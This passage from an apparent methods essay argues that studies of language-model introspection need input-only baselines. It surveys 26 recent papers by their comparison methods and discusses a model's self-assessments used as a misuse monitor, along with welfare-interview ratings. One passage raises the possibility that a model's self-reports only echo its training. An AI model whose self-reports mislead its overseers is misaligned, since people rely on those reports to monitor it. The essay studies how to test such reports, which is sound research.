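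If the private information completely duplicates the public cues, even this test won't detect it. Researchers then have to change the model while keeping the prompts the same. They could train one version to refuse questions about lock-picking and another to answer them, then ask each to predict its own responses. A baseline trained on the combined record, without information about which version is answering, can't beat 50% on those questions when each version gets them equally often. If both versions predict their own responses correctly, the prompts can't explain their accuracy. The result would still need the same checks for causal bypassing as other interventions.

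The most serious objection to requiring an input-only baseline is that a weak one gives false assurance, as happened with the Story Cloze Test. A paper could meet the requirement by beating a word-count baseline and then claim that the prompt doesn't explain its result. Reporting several baselines of increasing strength reduces this risk. So does plotting the baseline's score against the number of training examples, because a score that is still rising has not reached its limit.

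Researchers can also test the baseline by planting a cue. They might relabel some of the requests so that the label depends on a combination of two words, then check that the baseline learns the rule. If it misses the planted cue, its failure on the real labels is poor evidence that the prompts contain no cues.

The best protection is to publish the prompts, labels, self-reports and baseline predictions for every item, so that others can try a stronger baseline. Blandfort and Pawar released enough data for anyone to recalculate their results without running a model. Readers can't do this if a paper reports only two averages, and they also lack the counts needed for a paired test.

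These objections are good reasons to be careful about what a baseline proves, but researchers should still include one. The quickest versions take minutes to run on data they already have. The requirement should apply to claims that rest on a model's accuracy across different prompts, since a baseline would add nothing to a test in which the prompt never changes.

### What recent studies compare against

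The table below groups 26 papers from 2025 and 2026 by their main comparison. They include *Latent Introspection*, *Would this change your answer?* and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). In the last, Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanations with those of models from other families that had given the same answer, and found that the model's own explanations were better for predicting its behavior. The sample consists of papers that bear on the debate over self-knowledge, not a random selection, and several set out to criticize earlier work, so it probably makes normal practice look better than it is.

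| Main comparison | Papers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| None, or only chance | Comșa and Shanahan; Gondil; Ji-An and colleagues | 3 |
| Public facts or features of the text | Cheang and colleagues; Seo and colleagues; Singh and colleagues | 3 |
| Another model, or an earlier version, with no record of the tested model's behavior | Naphade and colleagues; Plunkett and colleagues; Song, Hu and Mahowald; Song, Lederman and colleagues; *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* | 5 |
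| Another model, or a probe on it, with examples from the tested model | Ashuach and colleagues; Guo and colleagues; Belinda Li and colleagues; Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues; Xiao and colleagues; *Would this change your answer?* | 6 |
| Other models' answers and measured behavior | Blandfort and Pawar | 1 |
| The same prompt with different alterations, or none | Hahami and colleagues; Lederman and Mahowald; Macar and colleagues; Rubin and colleagues; *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*; *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*; *Latent Introspection*; *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* | 8 |

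In 18 of these papers, the prompt could have revealed the answer. Twelve of the 18 relied mainly on other models for comparison, and only three on public facts or a classifier that reads the text. Another model can be a strong observer, but in five of the twelve papers it had no record of the tested model's behavior to study. A word-count or embedding baseline trained on such a record would take little effort to add and would not introduce another chatbot's tendencies into the comparison.

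The eight papers in the last row tested whether models notice changes to their activations. Derek Shiller of the research organization Eleos AI repeated experiments of this kind on a wide range of models. In *LLM Introspection* (2026), he concludes that other explanations account for much of the apparent introspection in open models. He argues that researchers with access to the leading companies' models now have to show that those models are different.

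AI laboratories also use self-reports, sometimes for purposes that don't require privileged access. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess the safety of each conversation after it responds. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger outside classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the outside classifier's labels were treated as correct, this score can't show that Claude knows anything an outsider doesn't. The method is attractive mainly for its low cost, since the model has already processed the conversation and only has to write a few more words. The relevant baseline is therefore an outside classifier that costs the same to run. The self-assessments also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, a benefit that comparing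 average scores could hide.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes interviews in which Mythos 5.1 rated its feelings about its circumstances. The ratings were mildly positive, very consistent across repeated interviews and similar to those of other recent models. Consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, since a model that had learned a standard answer would also be consistent. The model's most frequent concern was that it might answer positively only because it was trained to. An input-only baseline can't test whether the ratings are true, because nobody has an independent measure of the feelings they describe. Researchers could ask other models to predict the ratings from the interview questions alone, or ask Mythos 5.1 how a typical AI assistant would answer. If the predictions or answers matched its actual ratings, the ratings would provide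 no evidence about Mythos 5.1 in particular.
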